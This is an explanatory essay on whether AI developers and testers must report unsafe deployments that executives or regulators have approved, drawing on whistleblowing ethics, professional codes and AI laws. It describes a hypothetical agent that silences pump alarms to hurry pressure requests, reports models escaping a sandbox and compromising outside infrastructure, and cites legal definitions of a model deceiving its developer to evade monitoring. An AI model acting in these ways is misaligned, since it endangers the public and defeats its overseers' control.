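# Duties of AI developers and employees to report unsafe deployments, and whether official approval settles the question

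## What is an unsafe deployment, and who can officially approve one?

People who build or test AI systems sometimes conclude that a system is unsafe after someone with authority has cleared it for use. In one hypothetical case, a test engineer works for a company that sells water utilities an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. In March, a few weeks after a government laboratory had tested the model, the company's executives approved the agent for reading sensor data and drafting advice to human operators. In July, the product team let the agent send commands to the pumps. The engineer finds in the logs that when an operator asks for pressure quickly, the agent sometimes silences an alarm that would have slowed it down. Her manager listens to her concern, then replies that the executives approved this system in March.

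Does she have a duty to report what she found, and to whom? How much weight should the approval carry against her own judgment?

In the engineer's case, the people in charge know about the system and have approved it, unlike the hidden crime suggested by "whistleblowing", the usual word for this kind of reporting. There may be no crime either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, points out that many whistleblower protections centre on violations of the law, while a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not break any law.

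### Insiders, deployments and the word "unsafe"

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who knows of a system through their work. The law sometimes protects a wider group. The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), protects people who report breaches of Union law. Its opening chapter, *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, extends this protection to shareholders, board members, unpaid trainees, the staff of subcontractors, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. The European Commission's glossary entry *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* says such people matter because they are often the first to know about a threat to the public.

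Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether through a public launch, for a single customer, or only among the company's own staff. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies' safety teams, frontier companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. They reject an earlier definition, which covered only systems that no one outside the developer can use, because it excludes models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also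 available to outsiders. The wider definition is more useful to an insider, because approval of a public chatbot doesn't establish what the same model may do with the company's training code.

A test can also be a deployment if the system being tested can reach machines outside the test. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment) and compromised at least one other company's infrastructure.

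"Unsafe" can mean likely to cause harm, outside a stated standard (whether or not harm is likely), or outside the approved use, where the system might work well but nobody with authority has checked it for that use. People in a dispute can switch between these meanings without noticing. When the engineer worries about a burst main, she means that the deployment is likely to cause harm. Her manager may correctly answer that it meets the company's standard, if that standard covers bioweapons and cyberattacks but not pumps.

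Even a single company can set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet the second threshold but not the first, although OpenAI adds that its wider safety measures also address harms below the higher threshold.

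### Five kinds of approver

An official approval is a decision by a person or body with authority (the approver) that a system or use may go ahead.

Under the company's own policy, an executive decides whether to release a system. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has staff compile test results into one report and the planned safeguards into another. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads both and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. Senior leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Company approval can therefore mean either that the advisers agreed or that leadership overruled them. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. The board committee is formally a further check, but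 Not For Private Gain, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee only "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

A regulator decides whether a company or product complies with a rule. In AI, the rule is often about paperwork. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use, and to report on those risks. SB 53 also requires them to submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, Charnock and colleagues note. Meeting these requirements does not give a developer a licence, and a regulator's receipt of a summary is neither approval of the model nor evidence that the state agrees with the summary.

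Government testers produce results for the tests they choose to run. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that, as of May 2026, five large developers voluntarily give CAISI access to models before release, and that CAISI, which has no permanent legal standing, checks them for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. In October 2026, the Trump administration dropped its request that American developers withhold unreleased models from the British institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. Bommasani and colleagues warn that people may mistake pre-release tests for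 assurances of safety.

A court decides a legal question between the parties to a case. Suppose a customer sues the water utility over a flooded basement and loses because she cannot prove that the agent caused the flood. The judgment settles her claim but not whether the agent silences alarms.

A government lawyer advises an agency on whether the law allows it to act, for instance whether a statute lets a public water authority use software to control its pumps. The lawyer does not test the software. Sometimes the public cannot see the advice, and if officials act on it, its reading of the law is called a secret interpretation.

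### The scope of an approval

Every approval covers a particular version, use, standard, body of evidence and date. Together these make up its scope.

The version matters because the agent running in July may differ from the one the executives saw in March. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model fine-tuned or compressed from one below the "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no further safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. The old finding therefore carries over by default unless someone notices such a reason. Testers may also examine a different version from the one on sale. Developers give CAISI models with reduced guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testing those models is a good way to measure what they can do, but a poor way to learn how the finished product behaves.

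OpenAI's framework calls for a new review when a significant change in deployment conditions, such as a major new feature, makes the existing reports outdated. Control of the pumps looks like such a change. But the framework applies only if a deployment could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, so a water company's supplier with the same rule could decide in good faith that it needed no new review.

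The standard itself can change. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, as long as it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole framework, after its Astra model neared a critical cyber threshold.

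The engineer's best argument is that her evidence is new. Her logs come from July, so she doesn't have to claim that the executives misread anything in March. OpenAI itself treats the abilities drawn out in one-time testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Its employees may also request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they have some way to check what the approvers saw.

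OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to writing down why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may fail. Every six months, the company decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for example, capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

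### Permitted, safe, legitimate

A deployment is permitted if the right person approved it under the rules that apply, but approval does not make it safe, because safety depends on what the system will do. A decision is legitimate if it gives the people subject to it reason to accept it even when they disagree. They have more reason to accept it if they can read the reasons for it, if the decision-maker had a proper claim to decide, and if they have some way to contest the result.

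Whether a deployment is safe and whether it is permitted are separate questions. Pump control might be unsafe even if the March approval was worded loosely enough to permit it. A careful repair that an engineer shipped without a signature could be safe but not permitted. A surveillance agency might run an accurate, well-tested system on legal advice that nobody outside government may read. Its lawyers would call the system permitted and its engineers would call it safe, but the people under surveillance could not find out what rule applies to them.

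AI testing has a milder version of the same problem. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge the standard.

Executives, regulators, courts and government lawyers mainly judge whether a deployment is allowed, each under a different rule, though executives usually also judge whether it is safe by the company's own standard. Testers supply evidence about some hazards. A court probably has the best claim to legitimacy, since it normally hears both sides and gives its reasons in public, but that claim covers only the question it decided.

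### What an insider can do

The engineer has six options, listed from mildest to most severe. Severity here means roughly how far an option departs from what her employer expects and how hard it is to undo. She doesn't have to go through them in order, and she can combine them.

1. Stay silent. She might do so from fear, or from deference, which means acting on the approver's judgment instead of her own when the two conflict. The agent keeps its access to the pumps either way.
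2. Object internally. An internal report goes to a manager, a safety team, a hotline or the board, and so to people who may be able to reopen the approval. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about its implementation. Microsoft offers anonymity and protection from retaliation, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces.
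3. Refuse the work. This keeps her own hands off the deployment, but a colleague may take it over.
4. Resign. She loses access to the logs, and resignation alone warns nobody outside. She remains an insider.
5. Report externally. An external report goes to a regulator, legislator, inspector general or other authority outside the organisation. The EU directive uses the term more narrowly, for reports to the authorities that member states designate. It tells member states to encourage internal reporting first, and the Council of the European Union explained during the negotiations that this helps to resolve risks early and prevents unjustified damage to reputations. People who go straight to an authority would still keep their protection. A report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate is a protected disclosure, and whether hers would qualify depends on the statute.
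6. Disclose publicly. A public disclosure goes to the press, or the insider publishes it herself, and she cannot recall it. Bommasani and colleagues think that general information about risks can be public without weakening security, but that specific vulnerabilities call for care and advance notice to those who can fix them. The engineer could tell a newspaper that the agent silences alarms and leave out the instruction that makes it do so.

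## Do AI workers have a moral or professional duty to report?

Writers on the ethics of whistleblowing have mostly focused on public disclosure, the hardest of the engineer's six options to undo. The American business ethicist Richard De George drew up the conditions that The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes as the field's standard framework.

### De George's five conditions

De George wrote for engineers and other workers in large corporations who know something about the safety of a product. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. Going public is morally permissible if the first three of these conditions hold, and obligatory if all five do:

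1. The harm that the product will do is serious and considerable.
2. The worker has told their superiors.
3. If the superiors gave no satisfaction, the worker has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.
4. The worker has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the worker is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

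*The De George Criteria*, a teaching page based on De George's 1990 book, sets a less demanding standard. It requires a substantial threat of harm rather than harm that the product "will" do, and a reasonable chance of success rather than strong evidence that reporting would prevent the harm. An AI evaluator would meet this standard much more easily, because her evidence is usually statistical and the harm she fears usually hasn't happened.

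Suppose the engineer has logs of 400 urgent requests for pressure, that the agent silenced the alarm in 12 of them, and that no pipe has burst. If the 400 are a fair sample, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 5%, and a reasonable observer would accept that the agent silences alarms. But De George's observer must also accept that the company is wrong to leave the agent on the pumps. Whether it is wrong depends on how often a silenced alarm leads to a burst main, and logs from a period without bursts provide little evidence of that. With 50 urgent requests a day, the agent silences an alarm about 1.5 times a day. The town can then expect roughly one burst a year if one silenced alarm in 500 causes a burst, or roughly one a century if one in 50,000 does.

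She could avoid this problem by documenting a risk instead of predicting an accident. An observer can check whether the agent fails more often than the company's own standard allows, or whether anyone set a limit before connecting it to the pumps, without yet knowing whether a main will burst. Documenting the risk is harder for people who evaluate frontier models. If they fear an attack that kills thousands, they have no record of similar attacks from which to estimate the odds, so their most serious concerns may be the hardest to document.

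Whether the fifth condition is met depends on what outsiders can still do. A utility that reads about the alarms can disconnect the agent the same day, but going public can't undo the release of a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

De George's conditions apply only to going public. An engineer who can't satisfy the last two has no duty to call a newspaper, but that doesn't excuse her from telling her manager.

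### Davis's objections

The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this standard theory fits the known cases badly, with enough exceptions to overwhelm the rule. He describes three mismatches between the theory and the facts, which he calls paradoxes.

The first objection concerns the burden on whistleblowers. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* summarises the standard theory as resting on the principle that people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little burden to themselves. Whistleblowers usually bear a heavy burden, so on that principle few of them had a duty to report. De George's five conditions, as he worded them, don't mention this burden, so the objection counts more against the usual reason for accepting the conditions than against the conditions themselves.

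The second is missing harm. People often expose deceit or injustice that causes no physical injury, or speak up only after the injury is done. Davis tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster, when it was too late to save the crew.

The third is failure. Whistleblowers seldom stop what they expose, and if a duty requires strong evidence of success, almost nobody has one.

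A defender of De George can reply that someone who goes public without meeting all five conditions may still do something admirable, and that testimony about one disaster may prevent the next. The failure objection is harder to answer, at least when applied to the stricter wording, because an insider can rarely know how regulators or customers will react.

Davis argues instead that whistleblowing is mainly a way to avoid complicity in a wrong, and only secondarily a way to prevent it. CIO Wiki, an online reference work, quotes his 2003 version, under which an employee must blow the whistle when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work "will contribute" to the wrong unless she publicly reveals what she knows.

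This helps the evaluator when the harm she fears hasn't happened, because exposing a town to a danger without telling its residents can be wrong even if no pipe ever bursts. But she now has to show that the company is doing something seriously wrong, and she may not be able to if it has weighed the alarm data honestly and merely accepts more risk than she would.

### The developer and the bystander

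Suppose two other people at the company have the engineer's logs. One is the developer who wrote the pump controls. The other works on payroll software and came across the logs in a shared folder. The evidence is strong, both have taken their complaints as far as the board without result, and the utility would disconnect the agent if it knew.

Under De George's conditions, the developer and the payroll worker must both go public, because the duty doesn't depend on who built the product. Under Davis's theory, only the developer must, because nothing the payroll worker does contributes to the wrong.

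Suppose the utility has already heard about the alarms and doesn't care. De George's fifth condition then fails, so neither of them has a duty to go public. The developer's code is running the pumps, so under Davis's theory she may still have a duty to tell the townspeople what she knows, if telling them would end her part in the wrong.

It seems mistaken to excuse a bystander who could protect a town with one phone call. Davis could reply that the payroll worker has an ordinary duty to rescue people, which needs no special theory of whistleblowing. *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, offers another answer. In its example, someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and doesn't report it is complicit, because the silence breaks an obligation to speak up. If the same holds for safety, the payroll worker becomes complicit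 by keeping quiet.

Evaluators fall between developers and bystanders. The engineer built nothing, but if the company cites her test results to customers as evidence of safety, her work contributes to the deployment. Davis's theory then covers her, perhaps more clearly than it covers a programmer who wrote a minor component.

The theory works less well for people who have resigned. CIO Wiki points out that Davis counts only current insiders as whistleblowers. But the developer's code still runs the pumps after she leaves, and it is hard to see why her responsibility for it should end when her job does.

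### Reporting as part of the job

De George and Davis both treat whistleblowing as an individual's decision to break with the organisation. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), Ceva and Bocchiola argue that an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that whistleblowing becomes a duty when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability. Their later survey, *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), distinguishes "Extrema Ratio" views, which treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience, from "Deontic" views, which treat it as an ordinary practice through which members answer to one another and the organisation corrects itself. They think the two can work together. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, Bocchiola and Ceva add that an institution's own members should be primarily responsible for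 overseeing it.

On this account, the engineer should report the alarms as she would any other test result, without first proving that a disaster is likely or that her report will succeed. The payroll worker also has a duty to report, because he too is a member of the organisation. The company would need a working channel for such reports. OpenAI has a channel for concerns about its Preparedness Framework, but reporting through it is optional.

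*Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) criticises a related theory by the political theorists Ceva and Ferretti. It argues that disclosure should stay a last resort, and that people's responsibility depends on their power to resist a bad practice, which varies with their rank. The first point is persuasive for public disclosure, since a company could hardly function if its staff took every worry to the press. But staff can easily take every worry to the safety team without disrupting the company. The second point seems right at any stage, since the head of deployment can stop a launch but a junior tester can't.

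This theory also fits private AI companies less well. Ceva and Bocchiola draw on cases such as Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who disclosed US government secrets. A government owes the public an account of what it does in the public's name, but a company may owe one only because a law requires it or because it has published a safety policy that people rely on.

### Loyalty, confidentiality and cost

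Scholars disagree about whether whistleblowing is disloyal by definition, according to Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. The engineer owes her employer some loyalty because it pays her and relies on her discretion. But an internal report can be an act of loyalty, since the executives who approved the agent for reading sensors may well want to know what the product team did with it in July. The conflict between loyalty and reporting begins when she goes outside the company. Writers on engineering ethics usually resolve it by ranking the duties, and *Whistle-blowing and morality* cites textbooks that put the public's safety above obedience to an employer.

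Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because she gave her word. A promise to protect trade secrets is a good reason not to publish the agent's code, but a much weaker reason to hide a danger from the people exposed to it. Two professional societies have written exceptions of this kind into their codes. One, the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), forbids engineers to reveal information without the client's or employer's consent unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. A separate clause on clients' confidential business affairs has no exception, but NSPE's ethics board has read the confidentiality rules together with the duty to protect the public.

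The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, has a narrower exception to confidentiality. It permits disclosure of confidential information only when it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, and only to "appropriate authorities" (ACM, 2018). An engineer who relied on this exception could take her logs to a regulator but would struggle to justify giving them to a newspaper.

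The most serious objection to a duty to report is the harm that reporters can suffer. Employers have demoted, bullied and fired whistleblowers, and some have gone to prison, so the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) asks whether whistleblowing goes beyond the call of duty. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes Alford's (2007) claim that most whistleblowers who lose their jobs also lose their homes. That claim covers only people who had already lost their jobs, so it overstates the expected harm from sending a message to the safety team. The risk of severe harm can excuse someone from public disclosure, but it rarely excuses telling no one. An employer that punishes staff for reporting also can't credibly cite that punishment as proof that they had no duty to report.

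### How the professional codes word the duty

The NSPE rule closest to the engineer's situation applies when someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. The engineer must then notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The engineer doesn't have to prove that notifying them will help.

The ACM duty begins earlier, because computing professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", whether or not anyone has overruled them. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but the code does not require it. ACM also tells professionals to assess the situation carefully before reporting, because capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm. An earlier version of the code covered only dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage". The current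 code dropped that threshold, so it also covers many smaller risks.

An ACM provision on machine learning also calls for extraordinary care. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it.

Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The IEEE code doesn't specify whom members should tell or whether they should go to their employer first. Members also promise not to injure anyone's reputation or employment by false or malicious actions, which partly serves the same purpose as ACM's warning.

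Twelve silenced alarms in 400 would trigger the ACM duty and probably the IEEE one, because both cover things that "might" cause harm or danger. Neither requires the proof that De George wants before a worker must go public. A duty to tell a responsible person can reasonably start from weaker evidence, since that person can investigate before a mistaken report harms anyone.

### Who is bound, and what happens if they stay silent

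ACM wrote its general code of ethics for computing professionals, including anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* also includes software testers in the profession. But the general code is enforceable only through membership, and an article in *Communications of the ACM* bases the obligation to follow it on the consent members gave when they joined.

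Under ACM's enforcement procedures, anyone may file a complaint against a member, typically within 180 days of the alleged violation, but the chair of the ethics committee can decline it. If the complaint goes to a full hearing before ACM's council, three-quarters of the council's members must vote for a sanction. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing in ACM journals or expulsion. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision of ACM's code, told Xconomy that discipline under the previous code "didn't happen a lot" and that the society now aimed for dialogue (*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018).

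IEEE has a phone and web line, run by an outside company, where people can report possible violations anonymously. It also prohibits retaliation against members, staff and non-members who raise concerns in good faith, but it cannot force an AI company to keep an employee who does so.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers publishes opinions on cases, but the society's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* cautions that they are not legal advice. US states, which license professional engineers, can impose a stronger sanction by withdrawing the licence.

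Licensing laws reserve certain work, such as certifying structural designs, for licence holders, but they generally don't cover training or testing AI models. Most AI researchers therefore have no licence to lose, and one who ignores a danger risks little from any professional body. A researcher who refuses to approve a model also has little leverage, because the company can ask any other employee to do it, whereas a builder whose structural engineer refuses to certify a design has to find another licensed engineer who will.

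### When an authority has already approved the danger

NSPE's ethics board has considered several cases in which officials had approved a structure that an engineer thought dangerous. In one, an engineer hired to find the cause of a fire noticed that recent alterations had left the building unstable, though a county official had issued a certificate of occupancy after the work. The engineer told his client and phoned the official, who didn't call back. The board held that he had to pursue the matter further and write to the official's supervisor, the fire marshal or another agency with jurisdiction, even though collapse wasn't imminent.

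In another case, a local government engineer had closed a bridge because its wooden piles were rotten. A public works director had a retired inspector look at it, then reopened it with two extra supports and a five-ton weight limit. Neither the director nor the inspector was an engineer. Log trucks and tankers crossed the bridge regularly. The board concluded that the engineer should have pressed his supervisor to enforce the limit and, if that failed, gone to state or federal transport officials, the licensing board and others. Much like the engineer's manager at the AI company, the people in charge knew about the problem and went ahead anyway. The board didn't treat their decision as settling the matter, though it might have given more weight to a competent inspection.

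The duty was weaker in a third case, in which a town had approved a barn extension that removed parts of the columns and footings holding up the roof. The engineer who had built the barn feared that it would collapse under snow. He told the town supervisor, who promised to look into it but did nothing. NSPE's board thought the danger less imminent and less widespread than at the bridge, and noted that the bridge engineer had a specific responsibility as a public employee. It concluded that the barn's builder should write to the owner and the supervisor, keep watching, and go to county or state building officials only if a written deadline passed without action.

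The ACM code comes with fictional case studies, two of which involve approved systems. In the first, an ethics review board has allowed a medical research team to link three sets of anonymised data, and a team member then proposes publishing the software that links them. ACM advises the team to consult the board again, because the board's members may lack the expertise to see that releasing the code amounts to releasing the merged data. In the second, an outside researcher finds a security flaw in a heart monitor that regulators in several countries have approved. ACM credits the company for working with regulators and for investigating the flaw instead of relying on the approvals.

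De George's conditions, in his own wording, describe a conflict between the worker and the company's policy and don't mention regulators. Outside approval would matter most to the fourth condition, because an impartial observer may trust the approver unless the worker can show what it missed. Davis's theory, as CIO Wiki quotes it, makes no exception for wrongs that have been approved, and the IEEE code makes none for approved dangers.

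Under ACM's advice, the engineer would first take her July logs back to the executives, who approved a different use in March. If they read the logs and keep the agent on the pumps, they have overruled her, and under NSPE's standard she should write to the utility and the authority that oversees its water supply. How long she should wait would depend, as in the barn and bridge cases, on how soon a main might burst and how many people it would affect.

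## What does the law require AI workers to report, and when does it protect them?

The main AI safety laws in the United States and the European Union require companies to report. None of them makes an engineer's professional duty to report a legal one. Some of the laws also give workers a right to report, which means that an employer may not punish them for reporting.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to notify certain staff of their "rights and responsibilities" under its whistleblower section. That section gives staff no duty to report, although the phrase suggests one. Illinois copied the wording into its own law, also without adding a duty to report. An employee's contract or job description may still require her to report incidents.

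### What companies must report

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the deadlines in California and in the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out the EU AI Act's requirements for developers of general-purpose models. New York's deadlines come from its RAISE Act, which the law firm Cooley summarises in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois set its own in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315.

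| Rules | In force in December 2026? | Company's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

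In California, a "critical safety incident" usually means harm has already happened, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The one exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The engineer's 12 silenced alarms have hurt nobody, and nothing suggests that the agent was deceiving its developer. The silenced alarms wouldn't count as serious disruption under the European code, though a burst main might.

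California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72-hour period will begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Neither statute specifies whose knowledge counts. Since a company learns mostly through its staff, an internal report could start the reporting period, and it would at least leave a dated record that the company had the facts. A large developer that misses California's deadline faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

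### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The American proposals to protect AI workers grew out of a dispute over contracts. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. The company backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article arguing for stronger protection.

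OpenAI required departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, even using only public facts, or lose their vested equity, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI. OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. But American law still generally lets people sign away their right to speak, and although courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against whistleblowers, few employees can predict when.

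In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

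Lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that the agreements broke securities law. The workers were worried about dangerous AI, but the violation their lawyers could point to was of rules that protect investors.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for making a protected report, or from using a policy or contract to prevent one. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the engineer's employer only bought its model from such a developer, the law's whistleblower section doesn't apply to her.

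Even at a frontier developer, an employee is covered only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A test engineer might qualify, but the payroll worker who found the logs in a shared folder would not, and the programmer who wrote the pump controls probably wouldn't either. An early draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI considered close to ideal. The California Legislature left them out of the final definition, so an evaluator from an outside firm may see the same test results as a covered employee without having the same protection.

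The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The risk has to be a foreseeable and material one that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of these ways:

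- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A flooded street is far below this threshold. If the agent could contaminate a city's water, there might be enough victims, but the engineer would still have to show that silencing an alarm counts as evading the operator's control. As an example of a gap in the draft, LawAI described a model that gives extremely effective guidance on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. The draft had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final list of weapons also omits conventional explosives.

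A covered employee can take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include the press or California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies send their incident reports to that office. An employee who reported a danger to the office would need protection from another law.

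Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, and the company must update her every month on its investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. So if an employee reports what she thinks was an executive's honest mistake in approving a model, without accusing him of wrongdoing, she should expect him to read her report.

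If the company punishes her anyway, she only has to show, on the balance of the evidence, that her report was a contributing factor. The company then has the heavier burden of proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had legitimate, independent reasons and would have done the same without the report. Kodama and Chen advise consulting a lawyer before reporting, even through an internal channel, because the details of a report can determine whether the law protects it.

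### When an approval removes the protection

California's older and more general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers all employees, including the payroll worker. It protects people who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. Official approval can remove that protection by making a deployment legal, even if the deployment is no safer than before.

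Suppose a state rule banned AI agents from controlling water pumps without a permit. The engineer could report a violation while the company had no permit. Once the regulator issued the permit, she would have no violation to report, even though the agent would still silence alarms as often as before. She might keep her protection if she reasonably believed that the company had hidden her logs to get the permit, since hiding them would probably be illegal in itself.

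No law forbids most dangerous AI deployments, so companies don't need a permit for them. LawAI imagines a company that releases a model even though safety tests show that, with a little manipulation, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 doesn't protect the tester who reports it to the government.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act, a general employment law already in force, also protects these reports. An employer may not retaliate against an employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a practice that she believes in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The Act doesn't require her to suspect a violation, work in risk management or identify 50 potential victims. The imaginary permit wouldn't end her protection. Her employer could argue that nobody who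 knew about the regulator's review could still honestly believe in the danger, but she could answer that the regulator never saw the July logs.

New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers to public health and safety, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to good legislation by two advocates of stronger protection. That coverage matters more since the state amended its RAISE Act. The original version, which the governor signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. It also banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law firm Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendments deleted both provisions, and another firm, Davis Polk, also lists the lack of whistleblower protections among the differences from California's law. An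 employee who reports a deployment that the ban would have prohibited may now be reporting something legal.

SB 53's danger test does not require a violation of law, but the statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency's lawyers consider its use of a model lawful, an employee who relies on the danger test may have to dispute that legal advice as well as prove the danger. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

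A company's own approval has less effect under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified, in which a company could ignore its own policy without breaking any law. A covered employee can report a violation even if the chief executive waived a required safeguard for one release. But leadership can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The same release may comply once the new version drops the safeguard.

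Since 2016, federal law has also given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An engineer in Illinois who gives a regulator her logs because she fears a burst main would be protected from dismissal. But if the logs contain trade secrets and no law has been broken, she may still lack immunity from a lawsuit for disclosing them.

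### Federal employees and the air marshal

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal civil servants, which could include CAISI employees who test models. It protects them when they disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

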